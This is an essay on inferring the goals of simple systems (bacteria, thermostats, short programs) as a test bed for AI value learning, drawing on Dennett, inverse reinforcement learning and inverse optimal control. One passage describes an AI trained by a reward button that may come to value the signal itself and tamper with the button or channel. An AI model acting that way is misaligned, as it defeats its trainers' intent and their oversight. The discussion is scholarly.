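# Inferring the goals of bacteria, thermostats and simple programs as a test of value learning

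## Attributing goals, and why simple systems are a test of it

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine work out what people want, usually by watching what they do, so that it can act on their wishes. It is a special case of goal attribution, which means describing a system as pursuing some outcome in order to explain or predict what it does. People constantly attribute goals to one another, and often to dogs, plants and heating systems. To do the same, a machine needs an explicit method. One way to check a method is to try it on something far simpler than a person, such as a thermostat, a short program or a single cell.

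In December 2018, John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), proposed a test for anyone with an idea for aligning an AI with human values. In *The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment*, the reader is to put some *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, under a microscope, zoom in until four or five cells are visible, and satisfy the values of those particular cells. The reader plays an AI with a sophisticated brain, massive computing power and large resources, so satisfying a few cells ought to be easy.

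One of the three excuses Wentworth expects is that the task is trivial, because the cells just want to reproduce as fast as possible. Wentworth replies that this is the goal of evolution, not of the cell it produced. Evolution left the cell with fixed dispositions that roughly tracked reproductive fitness in some environments. The task is to serve those dispositions, even in new environments where they may no longer track fitness at all. Similarly, nobody wants a powerful AI to maximise human births just because evolution favoured fertility. This reply seems right, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) supports it. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that human errors can be treated as sensible behaviour in some ancestral environment, partly because this would require human goals to be roughly evolution's goals, "which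 is certainly not the case".

Another excuse is that cells have no consistent values and merely run a few hardcoded routines. Wentworth answers that humans have no consistent values either, so a method has to handle inconsistency somehow. That is fair, but it leaves open whether a bacterium's routines amount to inconsistent values or to none. The last excuse is that cells are too simple to learn or reflect. Wentworth answers that people will hit the same limit once the computational burden gets large enough. Commenters objected that people can at least begin to reflect, while *E. coli* cannot.

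### Stances and goals

Nate Soares gave an early account of why machines should have to learn values in a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, but its program might match its makers' intentions poorly. In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes the most demanding version of the remedy, which is to learn an explicit function for what people care about from their behaviour, then have the AI maximise it. This could let the AI do better than people do for themselves, rather than at best match them by imitation, but only if the method can separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. The idea is still widely used. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) places reinforcement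 learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model of human ratings and then optimise an AI system against it, in the same tradition of recovering one hidden objective.

Philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) gives the standard account of what goal attribution is for. It describes three ways to predict a system. An observer taking the physical stance works out what the system is made of and applies the laws of physics. An observer taking the design stance skips the physics and assumes that the system will do what it is designed to do. For example, almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that assumption fails and the observer has to use physics. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it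 ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett applies this stance to people, clams, chess computers and, notoriously, thermostats. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but Dennett holds that how well its predictions turn out is an objective fact.

### Policy, reward and planner

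Machine learning has its own vocabulary for attributing goals, which can be introduced with an example from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015). Alice is walking to dinner and takes the shortest route to the Vegetarian Cafe. Just before she arrives, she passes a donut shop, goes in and eats there.

Alice's policy is the rule that gives her next move, or the probability of each move, at every corner in town, including corners she never reaches. Her reward function assigns a number to each state or action: so much for a meal at the cafe, so much for donuts, perhaps a small cost per block. The usual assumption is that an agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time, with later ones counting for less:

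r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁ and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every step of delay. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann include all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias in it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from observed behaviour and a map of the town. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presents algorithms for doing this and gives "ascertaining the reward function being optimized by a natural system" as one of their uses, so applying IRL to an organism is a legitimate use of it.

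Inferring goals from behavior requires an assumption about the planner. According to *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the common assumption is that people act effectively to get what they want. Alice's behavior doesn't fit this assumption. If she wanted donuts, another branch was slightly nearer to her starting point, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. An observer who allows only for rational choice plus random slips has to explain her behavior that evening as random error.

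Evans and colleagues instead model Alice as a planner with a systematic bias, hyperbolic discounting, under which the value she places on a reward rises steeply as it gets close. Such a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In an invented example of Alice's walk, the cafe is worth 10 to her and donuts 6, and she divides each value by one plus the number of blocks still to go. At her door the cafe is seven blocks away and the nearest donuts four, so the cafe scores 10/8, or 1.25, against 6/5, or 1.2, and she sets off for the cafe. Four blocks later the cafe is three blocks away and the second donut branch only one, so the donuts score 3 and the cafe 2.5. She did not foresee this change because she expected to weigh the options later as she did at the door. On this reading, her dinner of donuts is evidence that she values the cafe more, though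 not by much.

The choice of planner can reverse the inferred goal. In another of the paper's examples, an agent picks the donut shop twice and the cafe once. From the same three walks, a model with hyperbolic discounting gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, while a model without it indicates a preference for donuts. Human judges who saw Alice's walk, along with earlier episodes in which she had favoured the cafe, also rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation. Their ratings are evidence of how people attribute goals, but they cannot show that people do so correctly, because Alice is invented and has no preferences beyond those written for her.

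The walk also hides an ambiguity about where in the world a goal lies. *Environmental goals*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes people training an AI to put an apricot on a plate. They press a button that sends it a reward signal. They intend a distal goal, which concerns the outside thing that usually causes the signal, here a real apricot on a real plate. Training might equally produce a proximal goal, which concerns the system's own sensor reading or internal state, here the arrival of the signal. The two goals produce the same behaviour as long as apricots are the only route to the signal, but lead to different behaviour once the AI can tamper with the button or the channel behind it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, describe how the agent itself may conclude that what satisfied its trainers was the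 sending of the reward, and "no observation can refute that". Someone watching a bacterium swim towards sugar must likewise decide whether its goal concerns the sugar in the water or the state of its receptors.

### Three questions

Asking whether a system has a well-defined goal runs three questions together:

1. Does a goal description predict the system better than a mechanical one?
2. Is the goal unique, or do several fit equally well?
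3. Does the goal still hold when the environment changes?

The answers can differ for the same system. Attributing a belief and a desire to Dennett's lectern doesn't help us predict what it will do. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. But we already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit.

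Accuracy alone can't decide whether a goal description is better, because a complete physical description would always be the most accurate. Dennett imagines a Martian who can compute the path of every particle, and who listens with an ordinary human as Mrs Gardner takes a phone call from her husband. He is bringing the boss to dinner and will pick up wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to compute the car's route through every junction. A goal description can therefore be useful because it supports the same prediction with much less information. It may still miss what matters for value learning. Evans and colleagues give the example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

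Dennett accepts that two rival interpretations of one individual may be about equally good, and better than any others. He thinks such radical ties hardly matter in practice for human beings, because a system with many senses and many ways of acting is connected to its surroundings at so many points that few interpretations fit. If so, ties should be most likely in simple systems. Wentworth, in a 2019 exchange with a commenter, expected fewer ties, because only certain levels of description keep exactly the quantities needed to predict one another, as the equations of fluid flow do for density and momentum. Uniqueness is harder to defend in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) than in either of these accounts, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that even a preference for simple explanations does not single out the right pair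 of planner and reward.

Knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind, begins with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. That description lets an observer guess what bears will do as the climate warms. The paper then constructs a case where such guessing fails. A medical AI chooses between two treatments, and its goal is known to be the best average outcome. It has learned the effects of both treatments exactly. Now some patients start to take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models of how the treatments work agree on everything anyone has observed. On one model, treatment B now succeeds in four cases out of five and treatment A in one out of five. On the other, A succeeds in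 four out of five and B in two. An observer cannot tell which model guides the AI and so cannot predict its choice, even though its goal is known and has not changed. The paper also derives the exact condition under which past behaviour lets an observer rule an action out.

### What a simple system adds

With people, all three questions are hard to check. No one has a full mechanical model of a person to compare with the goal description or can look up the person's true reward function, and moving a person into a very different environment is slow and often unethical. Simple systems remove some of these obstacles. A programmer can read every line of a short program. The designer of a grid-world agent wrote its reward function, so a researcher can compare the inferred reward with the true one. Biologists know much of the chemistry that steers *E. coli* and can change its surroundings in an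 afternoon.

Not every simple system has all of these advantages, and which ones it has affects what a failure means. If a method infers the wrong reward for an agent whose reward is known, then the method or its assumptions about the planner are at fault. If it finds no stable goal in a bacterium, the method may be weak, or there may be no goal to find. Knowing the bacterium's mechanism does not settle which, because no part of the chemistry is labelled as a goal.

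In 2019 Wentworth turned the microscope exercise into a research strategy. The strategy is to take a real system that looks somewhat like an agent, apply the best existing theory of agents to it, find where the theory fails, and fix the theory. The theory he had in mind describes an agent by its beliefs, which it updates on evidence, and its utility function, which scores outcomes and which it maximises on average. Wentworth tried this strategy on financial markets, which leave almost no opportunities for riskless profit. The standard theorems imply that a system with that property should behave as if it had a utility function, but markets generally don't have one. He fixed the theory by treating systems with internal state, including markets, as committees of agents, each with its own utility function.

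He thought that working out what an *E. coli* wants, and in what terms it models its world, was a natural stepping-stone to doing the same for people. He granted that bacteria and markets lack some things that matter for advanced AI, especially reflection and planned self-modification, so a theory built on them would probably be incomplete. He defended the approach by arguing that physicists needed Newton's theory of gravity before they could get to Einstein's.

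## What a thermostat wants

Household thermostats come in two main kinds. An on-off thermostat runs the furnace at full power or not at all. Set to 20 °C, it might start the furnace when the room cools to 19 and stop it when the room reaches 21. Between those temperatures, in what is called the dead band, it leaves the furnace as it is. At exactly 20 the furnace may be on or off, depending on which edge of the band the room reached last, so a rule based only on the current temperature cannot reproduce the thermostat's behavior. A proportional thermostat needs no memory of earlier temperatures. It supplies extra heat in proportion to how far the room is below the set point, and cuts back in proportion when the room is too warm.

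An engineer who knows either rule can predict the device's behavior without mentioning a goal. The thermostat is still useful because its mechanism is so simple that it is easy to see how many goals fit and which assumptions would favor one over another.

### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is an early defence of the claim that some machines have purposes of their own. The paper grew out of war work in which Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

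Rosenblueth and his co-authors call behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its movement has no final condition, even though someone designed it for a purpose and it runs in an orderly way. The torpedo differs because it uses negative feedback, which means that the remaining error controls its behaviour and signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it. Rosenblueth and his co-authors reserve the word "teleology" for purpose that works through negative feedback. They see no conflict with determinism, because such purpose doesn't require a cause that comes later than its effect.

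The paper never mentions thermostats, but both kinds fit its definition. They would count as non-predictive, like an amoeba that follows a source without anticipating its path, and unlike a cat that runs to where the mouse is going to be. A system can have a goal on this account and still miss it. If a machine chasing a moving light overshoots badly, the correction makes it overshoot further the other way, and its swings keep growing. Rosenblueth and his colleagues compare this to a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

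An error has to be measured against some goal, and the observer supplies that goal. A thermostat's feedback loop runs through the air in the room, the sensor and the switch, and feedback alone does not determine which of them the goal concerns. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concedes that its definition of purpose is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept because it is useful.

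### Three beliefs and one goal

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy considers an on-off thermostat with a two-degree dead band. He ascribes to it exactly three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on, the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo or its own beliefs.

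McCarthy says that the beliefs we attribute to a machine should be consistent and change sensibly with what it observes, and that the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two attributions account for the same behaviour, he prefers the one with fewer beliefs, which is why he attributes none to a stone. The thermostat meets these criteria, but McCarthy admits that nobody needs to attribute beliefs to it to understand it.

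McCarthy sees two modest benefits in ascribing beliefs to thermostats. The same beliefs can be ascribed to thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways, and ascribing them helps in finding faults. When the upstairs of his own house became too hot, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. The cause was a stuck valve, which kept the controller from shutting off the hot water, and neither thermostat was mistaken. McCarthy would also say that a thermostat still knows the room is cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because saying so helps with the repair. These are real uses, but a plumber with a diagram of the pipes would probably have listed the same possible faults.

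The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, offers a stricter test of when a goal explanation is worth having. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers all of those episodes and nothing else, but the goal unites them. A single thermostat seems to fail this test, since one short mechanical explanation covers every occasion on which it closes its switch. Thermostats as a class do better, because some bend a strip of metal and others measure electrical resistance, but they all regulate temperature.

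Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, rejects attributing mental states to thermostats. He writes that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. If "the hunk of metal on the wall" had beliefs, then so would most of the machines in the room, and the theory could no longer distinguish minds from livers. Searle says he is asserting this without argument. He thinks people talk as if thermostats had beliefs because tools are extensions of our purposes, which makes it natural to attribute mental states to them metaphorically.

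It hardly matters for prediction who is right. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) sets the dispute aside and asks only in what sense a thermostat behaves as if it were an agent, whether or not it lacks something that true agents have. But Searle's explanation does matter for value learning. If the thermostat's goal comes from the householder, a machine designed to serve that goal should consult the householder, because the setting may not match what the householder wants. The householder may, for example, have gone on holiday and forgotten to turn the heating down.

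### The room, the sensor or the water tank

Dennett is willing to grant the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but argues that they lack most of their apparent content. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. It can believe only that something is too F or too G, and that it should do K if it wants the thing to be more F. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other inputs and outputs, so its belief is about this particular boiler only because someone attached it to this one.

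He then adds to the device. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people and an ear so someone can tell it how cold the room is. It learns enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It chooses its fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the same internal organisation could do, until only one interpretation is left in practice, although others always remain possible in principle. This device would detect that someone had moved it to a water tank.

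McCarthy reached a similar view by comparing the problem to cryptography. Codebreakers never prove that a solution is unique, but they almost never find two different solutions "except for very short cryptograms". McCarthy expected that systems of practical interest would rarely have two interpretations that fit about equally well. A thermostat is simple enough to resemble a very short cryptogram, so several interpretations of its goals ought to fit.

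Suppose someone tapes a bag of ice over a thermostat's sensor, so that the sensor reads eight degrees below the rest of the room. An on-off thermostat set to 20 will now keep the sensor between 19 and 21 and the room between 27 and 29. If its goal is proximal (a sensor reading near 20), it is succeeding, but if its goal is distal (a room near 20), it is failing because of a false belief. McCarthy anticipated the second reading. He suggests giving the thermostat separate beliefs about what the temperature is and what it should be if one wants to allow for errors in the thermometer. Both readings predict the same behaviour, with or without the ice.

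If Dennett's enriched thermostat detected people opening windows and taking off their jumpers, and stopped relying on its temperature sensor, that would be evidence that its goal concerned the room rather than the sensor reading. The ordinary thermostat has no second source of information, so no experiment on its behaviour can produce such evidence. Some theories of content determine a device's goal from other facts, such as what it was selected or designed to do. Without such a theory, a machine told to satisfy the thermostat could wrap the sensor in a small heated box.

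### For which costs is a controller optimal?

Even if everyone agrees that the thermostat's goal is the temperature of the room, they still have to determine how much weight that goal has. Engineers often design a controller by writing down a cost function, such as a penalty for deviation plus a penalty for effort, and computing the rule that minimises it. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman studied the reverse problem of finding the cost functions for which a given linear controller is optimal. Since a cost is a reward with its sign reversed, this is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for a very simple class of systems.

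*On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965), a report for NASA, explains why people wanted to solve the inverse problem. Designers had software for computing optimal controllers, and they were trying one cost function after another until the result looked good. Their real criterion was their own judgement, and they adjusted the cost function to satisfy it. So even a machine's documented cost function may not describe what its designer wanted. Kalman hoped that the inverse problem would identify the controllers "which are optimal in any sense".

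For a proportional thermostat the calculation is short. Let x be the room's deviation from the set point, and u the heat supplied above the amount that holds the room there. The room and the thermostat obey

x′ = ax + bu and u = −kx.

The number a describes what a deviation does when left alone. It is negative for a house, because a room that is too warm loses heat faster and drifts back. The effect of heating on temperature is b, and k, the gain, is how strongly the thermostat responds. Assume that the thermostat minimises the total over time of qx² + ru², where q is the weight on deviation and r the weight on effort. Guess that the lowest total cost still to come from a deviation x has the form px². At each moment the best u must then minimise

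qx² + ru² + 2px(ax + bu),

which is the cost being paid now plus the rate at which the future cost changes, and the minimum must be zero. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −(pb/r)x, so k = pb/r. Putting this back into the expression and eliminating p leaves

q/r = k² − 2ak/b.

Only the ratio of the weights can be inferred, because doubling both leaves the thermostat's behaviour unchanged. With b = 1 and k = 0.5, the ratio is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 in a house with a = −0.1, and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 in a leakier house with a = −0.5. The same device with the same setting therefore seems to put about twice as much weight on temperature in the leakier house.

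One could instead say that its goal stayed at 0.35 and that it mistakenly believes it is still in the old house. Nothing in the device represents a, so an observer can attribute any believed value to it. With k = 0.5, a believed value of 0.25 gives a ratio of zero, and lower values can give any positive ratio. McGregor and colleagues build this freedom into their framework, which attributes a goal and a believed environment together. They show that every system, however simple, has at least a trivial description of this kind, and usually many. They regard this as a strength because it reflects the observer's choice in how to apply the intentional stance. It is less helpful to an observer who has to act on one of the descriptions.

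Sometimes no sensible pair of weights exists. Suppose the thermostat controls a vat instead of a house, and the vat holds a chemical reaction that gives off more heat the warmer it gets. Deviations then grow by themselves, with a = 0.1, and negative u means cooling. A controller with k = 0.15 still brings the vat back to its set point, since x′ = 0.1x − 0.15x = −0.05x. But the formula gives 0.0225 − 0.03 = −0.0075, a negative weight on deviation.

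Starting one degree off, the weaker controller accumulates 10 units of squared deviation and 0.225 of squared effort before the vat settles. The stronger one, with k = 0.2, accumulates 5 and 0.2. Because the stronger controller does better on both counts, no non-negative weighting of the two penalties could favour the weaker one.

As with Alice and the donuts, an observer can call this behaviour a mistake or change the assumptions. Brockett's paper on *Optimal Linear Systems with Polynomial* performance measures extends Kalman's problem from squares to higher even powers. If the cost is qx⁴ + ru⁴, the same derivation for b = 1 gives q/r = 3k⁴ − 4ak³. The weaker controller then has a positive ratio, because fourth powers penalise peaks more heavily and its peak effort is lower. To be optimal in the vat, a controller needs a k of at least 2a with squares, but only 4a/3 with fourth powers. As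 the power rises, the requirement approaches k > a, which any controller must meet to stabilise the vat.

| System | a | k | q/r with squares | q/r with fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2375 |
| Leakier house | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4375 |
| Reacting vat | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.0075 | 0.00017 |

Squared and fourth-power penalties both explain the thermostat's behavior in the two houses perfectly, but they imply different ways to help it. An hour at two degrees off is as bad as four hours at one degree off under the squared penalty, and as bad as sixteen hours under the fourth-power penalty.

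An even easier way to make the vat's controller optimal is to let the cost include a term that multiplies deviation by effort. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves, for systems that move in discrete steps, that every stabilising linear controller is then optimal for some positive-definite quadratic cost, meaning one that is positive unless deviation and effort are both zero. The same method works in continuous time. For the vat, u = −0.15x minimises the cost 0.0125x² + 0.2xu + u². The middle term lowers the cost when the controller cools a vat that is too hot or heats one that is too cold. It rewards the controller for doing what it does anyway, so the cost explains almost nothing about what the controller is for.

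Obermayer and Muckler note that any control system, even an unstable one, can be optimal if the cost function is chosen freely. To avoid this problem, they adopted Kalman's restrictions, among them a linear system, a single control variable and a quadratic cost. They then assumed that a human operator steering a machine was optimising something, and used published mathematical models of operators to compute what it might be. The data were inconclusive, because some of the models did not fit the theory, although certain trends were consistent with operators who optimise.

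Adding variables does not remove the problem. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) treats controllers that run for a fixed time, with separate penalties for effort, for deviation along the way, and for deviation at the end. Even an observer who knows the effort penalty generally cannot recover the other two, although the paper gives conditions under which the answer is unique. This qualifies Dennett's argument, because extra senses and ways of acting can establish that a device's goal concerns room temperature, but they do not by themselves determine how it trades temperature against fuel.

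### What the dead band reveals

If the on-off thermostat's only goal were to minimize squared deviation from 20, it would switch the furnace at every slight departure. To make its dead band look rational, an observer has to add something to the goal, most obviously a penalty for each switch, since frequent switching wears out equipment.

Given that assumption, the width of the band reveals the size of the charge. Suppose that the room warms at h degrees an hour with the furnace on and cools at c degrees an hour with it off, and that the band extends w degrees either side of the set point. The temperature then rises and falls in straight lines and spends equal time at every point in the band, so the average squared deviation is w²/3. Each cycle takes 2w/h + 2w/c hours and contains two switches. If squared deviation costs q an hour and a switch costs s, the average hourly cost is

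qw²/3 + s / [w(1/h + 1/c)].

Let s be the penalty for each switch and q the penalty for an hour spent one degree off target. The total penalty is lowest when s/q = (2/3)(1/h + 1/c)w³, where h and c are the room's warming and cooling rates in degrees an hour, and w is how many degrees the temperature drifts from the target before the thermostat switches. If w is one degree and the room warms at four degrees an hour and cools at two, s/q is 0.5, so one switch is as bad as half an hour spent one degree off. In a better-insulated house, where the room warms at five degrees an hour and cools at one, s/q is 0.8, so the same thermostat seems to give more weight to avoiding switches.

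The penalty for switching is still an assumption. The band would be just as rational if switching carried no penalty and the goal treated all temperatures between 19 and 21 as equally good. One could test these explanations by installing a switch that wears out faster and seeing whether the band widens. In an ordinary thermostat it would not, because the band is a fixed setting. If the band reflects a trade-off between comfort and wear, the manufacturer made that trade-off for houses in general.

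### Being a model and having one

The governor associated with James Watt, once used on steam engines, works much like a proportional thermostat. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the steam valve, and as it slows, they drop and open the valve. In 2020 Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg described the governor as performing inference.

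Their description belongs to a framework called active inference, in which an agent perceives by changing its predictions to fit its sensations, and acts by changing the world to fit its predictions. It pursues goals because it predicts the states it finds rewarding. Baltieri and Buckley (2019) argue in *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops* that the model producing these predictions need not be accurate, as long as it captures what matters for acting.

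Such a model can be far from the truth. In *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) simulate a controller that must bring a block on a frictionless surface to rest at a chosen point. A conventional controller would combine an accurate model of the block with a goal that penalizes deviation and effort. Theirs instead encodes the goal in a false model of the block, in which an imaginary spring pulls it to the target and an imaginary damper slows it down. The controller then acts to make the block move as the model predicts.

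In this case, behaviour can separate the designs. When an unmodelled outside force pushed on the block, the conventional controllers drifted away from the target, while the controller with the imaginary spring coped. But the comparison tests only two particular designs, and it does not show that a device must contain a belief about springs to cope with unexpected forces. The paper also shows that the imaginary-spring controller is equivalent to integral control, a standard engineering method that responds to accumulated error.

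Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that a Watt governor can be described as performing inference, but think it is best described as being, to an outside observer, a model of its environment, rather than as having a model that it uses. They consider it reasonable to say that a system has a model if this leads to new, testable predictions, and they think the difference between being and having a model is a matter of degree.

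The proportional thermostat allows such a test. Suppose it weighed deviation against effort at 0.35 and had a model of how its house loses heat. In the leakier house, deviations fade faster on their own, so extra heating is less worthwhile and the best gain falls from 0.5 to about 0.27. A thermostat that used its model would lower its gain after the move. The ordinary one stays at 0.5, which a Bayesian comparison of agent and device would count as evidence that it is a device with a fixed response.

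## Short programs whose code can be read

Like the thermostat, the imaginary robot in Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) has a fixed response to whatever its sensor registers. But it also moves around and acts on things at a distance, so there are more ways to check whether a goal describes it well. It has a camera and a laser on a turret, and its whole program is a loop:

1. Move forward a set distance.
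2. Sweep the camera and compute the average amounts of red, green and blue in the image.
3. If the amount of blue is above a threshold, stop and fire the laser at the part of the scene that looks blue.
4. Go back to step 1.

Someone watching the robot would conclude that it destroys blue objects, perhaps because a hospital built it to burn away cancer cells stained with blue dye. In that setting, "it minimises blue" is a good description because it is short and predicts what will happen to the next blue object without mentioning pixels.

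Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector displays a blue hologram. Destroying the projector would reduce the amount of blue, but the robot fires through the hologram instead, and does the same every time it returns. Next, someone fits the robot with a lens that makes yellow things look blue. The robot doesn't resist the lens or correct for it, and starts shooting yellow things.

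An observer can still defend the goal by attributing a false belief, as with the thermostat and the bag of ice. Perhaps the robot thinks the hologram is solid. Alexander makes this defence harder by adding a side module with human-level intelligence, which cannot read the robot's code or change what it does. The module watches its own behaviour and concludes that it is on a quest to rid the world of blue. Alexander then teaches it exactly how holograms work, but the robot still fires at the hologram. With the lens on, the module knows that it is shooting yellow things, and may be horrified. The observer could attribute the false belief to the loop that controls the laser instead of the module, but no evidence can change that belief, so it adds nothing to a description of the loop.

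Other goals don't fit the robot's behavior either. If its goal were to have its camera register as little blue as possible, it could turn away from blue things or, as one commenter suggested, find a mirror and burn out its own camera. If its goal were to shoot at as much blue as possible, it would stay in front of the hologram and fire all day, but it moves on. Alexander considers a goal with exceptions for holograms and lenses, and dismisses it as overfitting. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and that any goal belonged to whoever had it built. Searle made much the same point about thermostats.

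We can work out from the code what the robot will do in any room and behind any lens, including the cases where "it minimises blue" gives the wrong prediction, but not what would count as helping it. Adding an explicit goal to the program wouldn't resolve this. Wei Dai, a commenter on Alexander's post, described a robot that behaves in the same way but models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and has a utility function that gives blue cells negative value. We can read that function, but the world is not a grid of coloured cells, so it is still unclear what the robot wants less of. One reply was that it wants less blue in its grid, in which case tampering with the camera would work as well as firing the laser. Another was that its rule for choosing actions probably matches no coherent preference about the real world. A third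 commenter thought the question didn't matter for the robot, and that we can simply ask people what they want.

### Optimal in an imagined world

McGregor and colleagues give a precise account of how far behaviour can determine a goal. They assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, which someone with the code can in principle work out. At each time step, the system produces one of a finite set of actions, possibly at random, and receives one of a finite set of sensor values. Its next action can depend on all its past actions and sensor values, and its internal workings are irrelevant to the account.

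The observer then imagines an environment that receives the system's actions and returns the sensor values. At each step, this environment may also produce a success signal, which the system never sees. The goal is to maximise the probability of at least one success. If no other system would have a better chance of success in the imagined environment, the observer may attribute that environment to the system as its combined beliefs and goal. This method does not use the real environment, which inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes is known.

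*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) contains the definitions and proofs. Every system has at least a trivial interpretation, because all systems do equally well in an environment where success never happens, just as every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere. An observer may therefore say that the blue-minimizing robot, or a robot that spins on the spot, is pursuing a goal it can never achieve.

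This attribution predicts nothing, because it fits every possible behaviour. A more informative attribution would specify an environment in which only that system is optimal, so that its goal and beliefs fully determine what it does. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an environment exists for every deterministic system and for no others.

Random systems fail because they are never the only optimum. If a system tosses a coin to choose between two actions, its chance of success is the average of the chances it would have by always choosing one or always choosing the other. At least one of those alternatives must do at least as well as the coin toss.

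For a deterministic program, the proof constructs a suitable environment that sends random sensor values. As long as the system does what the program would do, it has a 3/4 probability of success at each step. Once it acts differently, it can no longer succeed. The program is therefore certain to succeed eventually, but any other system might act differently before its first success, and so has some chance of failing.

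If its program is deterministic, the blue-minimizing robot therefore has a goal that explains everything it does. The explanation also gives it the belief that it will lose all hope of success unless it follows its program exactly. This still works with holograms and lenses, because the environment in the proof exposes the robot to every possible camera image. But the explanation only restates the program as a belief. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such a belief would rarely if ever help to explain a real system, and they acknowledge that their framework does not yet provide a way to judge which attributions are better. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because one might have hoped that agents behave in some distinctive way. In this framework the only distinctive feature is determinism, which a clock also has. Telling agents from other systems by their behaviour therefore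 requires further assumptions about which goals are plausible.

The result also depends on comparing the system with every possible alternative. Suppose a driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit but has no memory, and so must treat every exit alike. If the driver turns off with probability p at each exit, the chance of success is (1 − p)p, which is highest at p = 1/2, where it is 1/4. The only optimal driver without memory is therefore one that chooses at random. McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits on memory or other resources might help to identify the more natural attributions.

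### Acting as if success has not come yet

A system's beliefs should change as it gains experience, and in this framework they have to change in an unusual way. In the environment just described, a program that can output 0 or 1 and always outputs 0 succeeds with probability 1. A program that outputs 0 ten times and then switches to 1 fails only if it does not succeed in the first eleven steps, which has probability (1/4)¹¹, or about one in four million. The first program is the only optimal one, but by a tiny margin.

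Now change the environment so that after the first success it requires 1 instead of 0. Always outputting 0 is still uniquely optimal, because only the first success counts. After one step, however, the system cannot tell whether it has succeeded. Ordinary Bayesian updating puts the probability at 3/4 that it has, so that the environment now requires 1, and at 1/4 that it hasn't. Given those beliefs, the chances of a success from here on are:

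always output 0: 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 13/16

always output 1: 1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1 = 15/16

A wrong output still gets a 3/4 chance because the output only affects later steps. With these beliefs, an agent that wanted a success from now on should switch to 1. The program keeps outputting 0, so an attribution that fitted the program at the first step seems to fail at the second.

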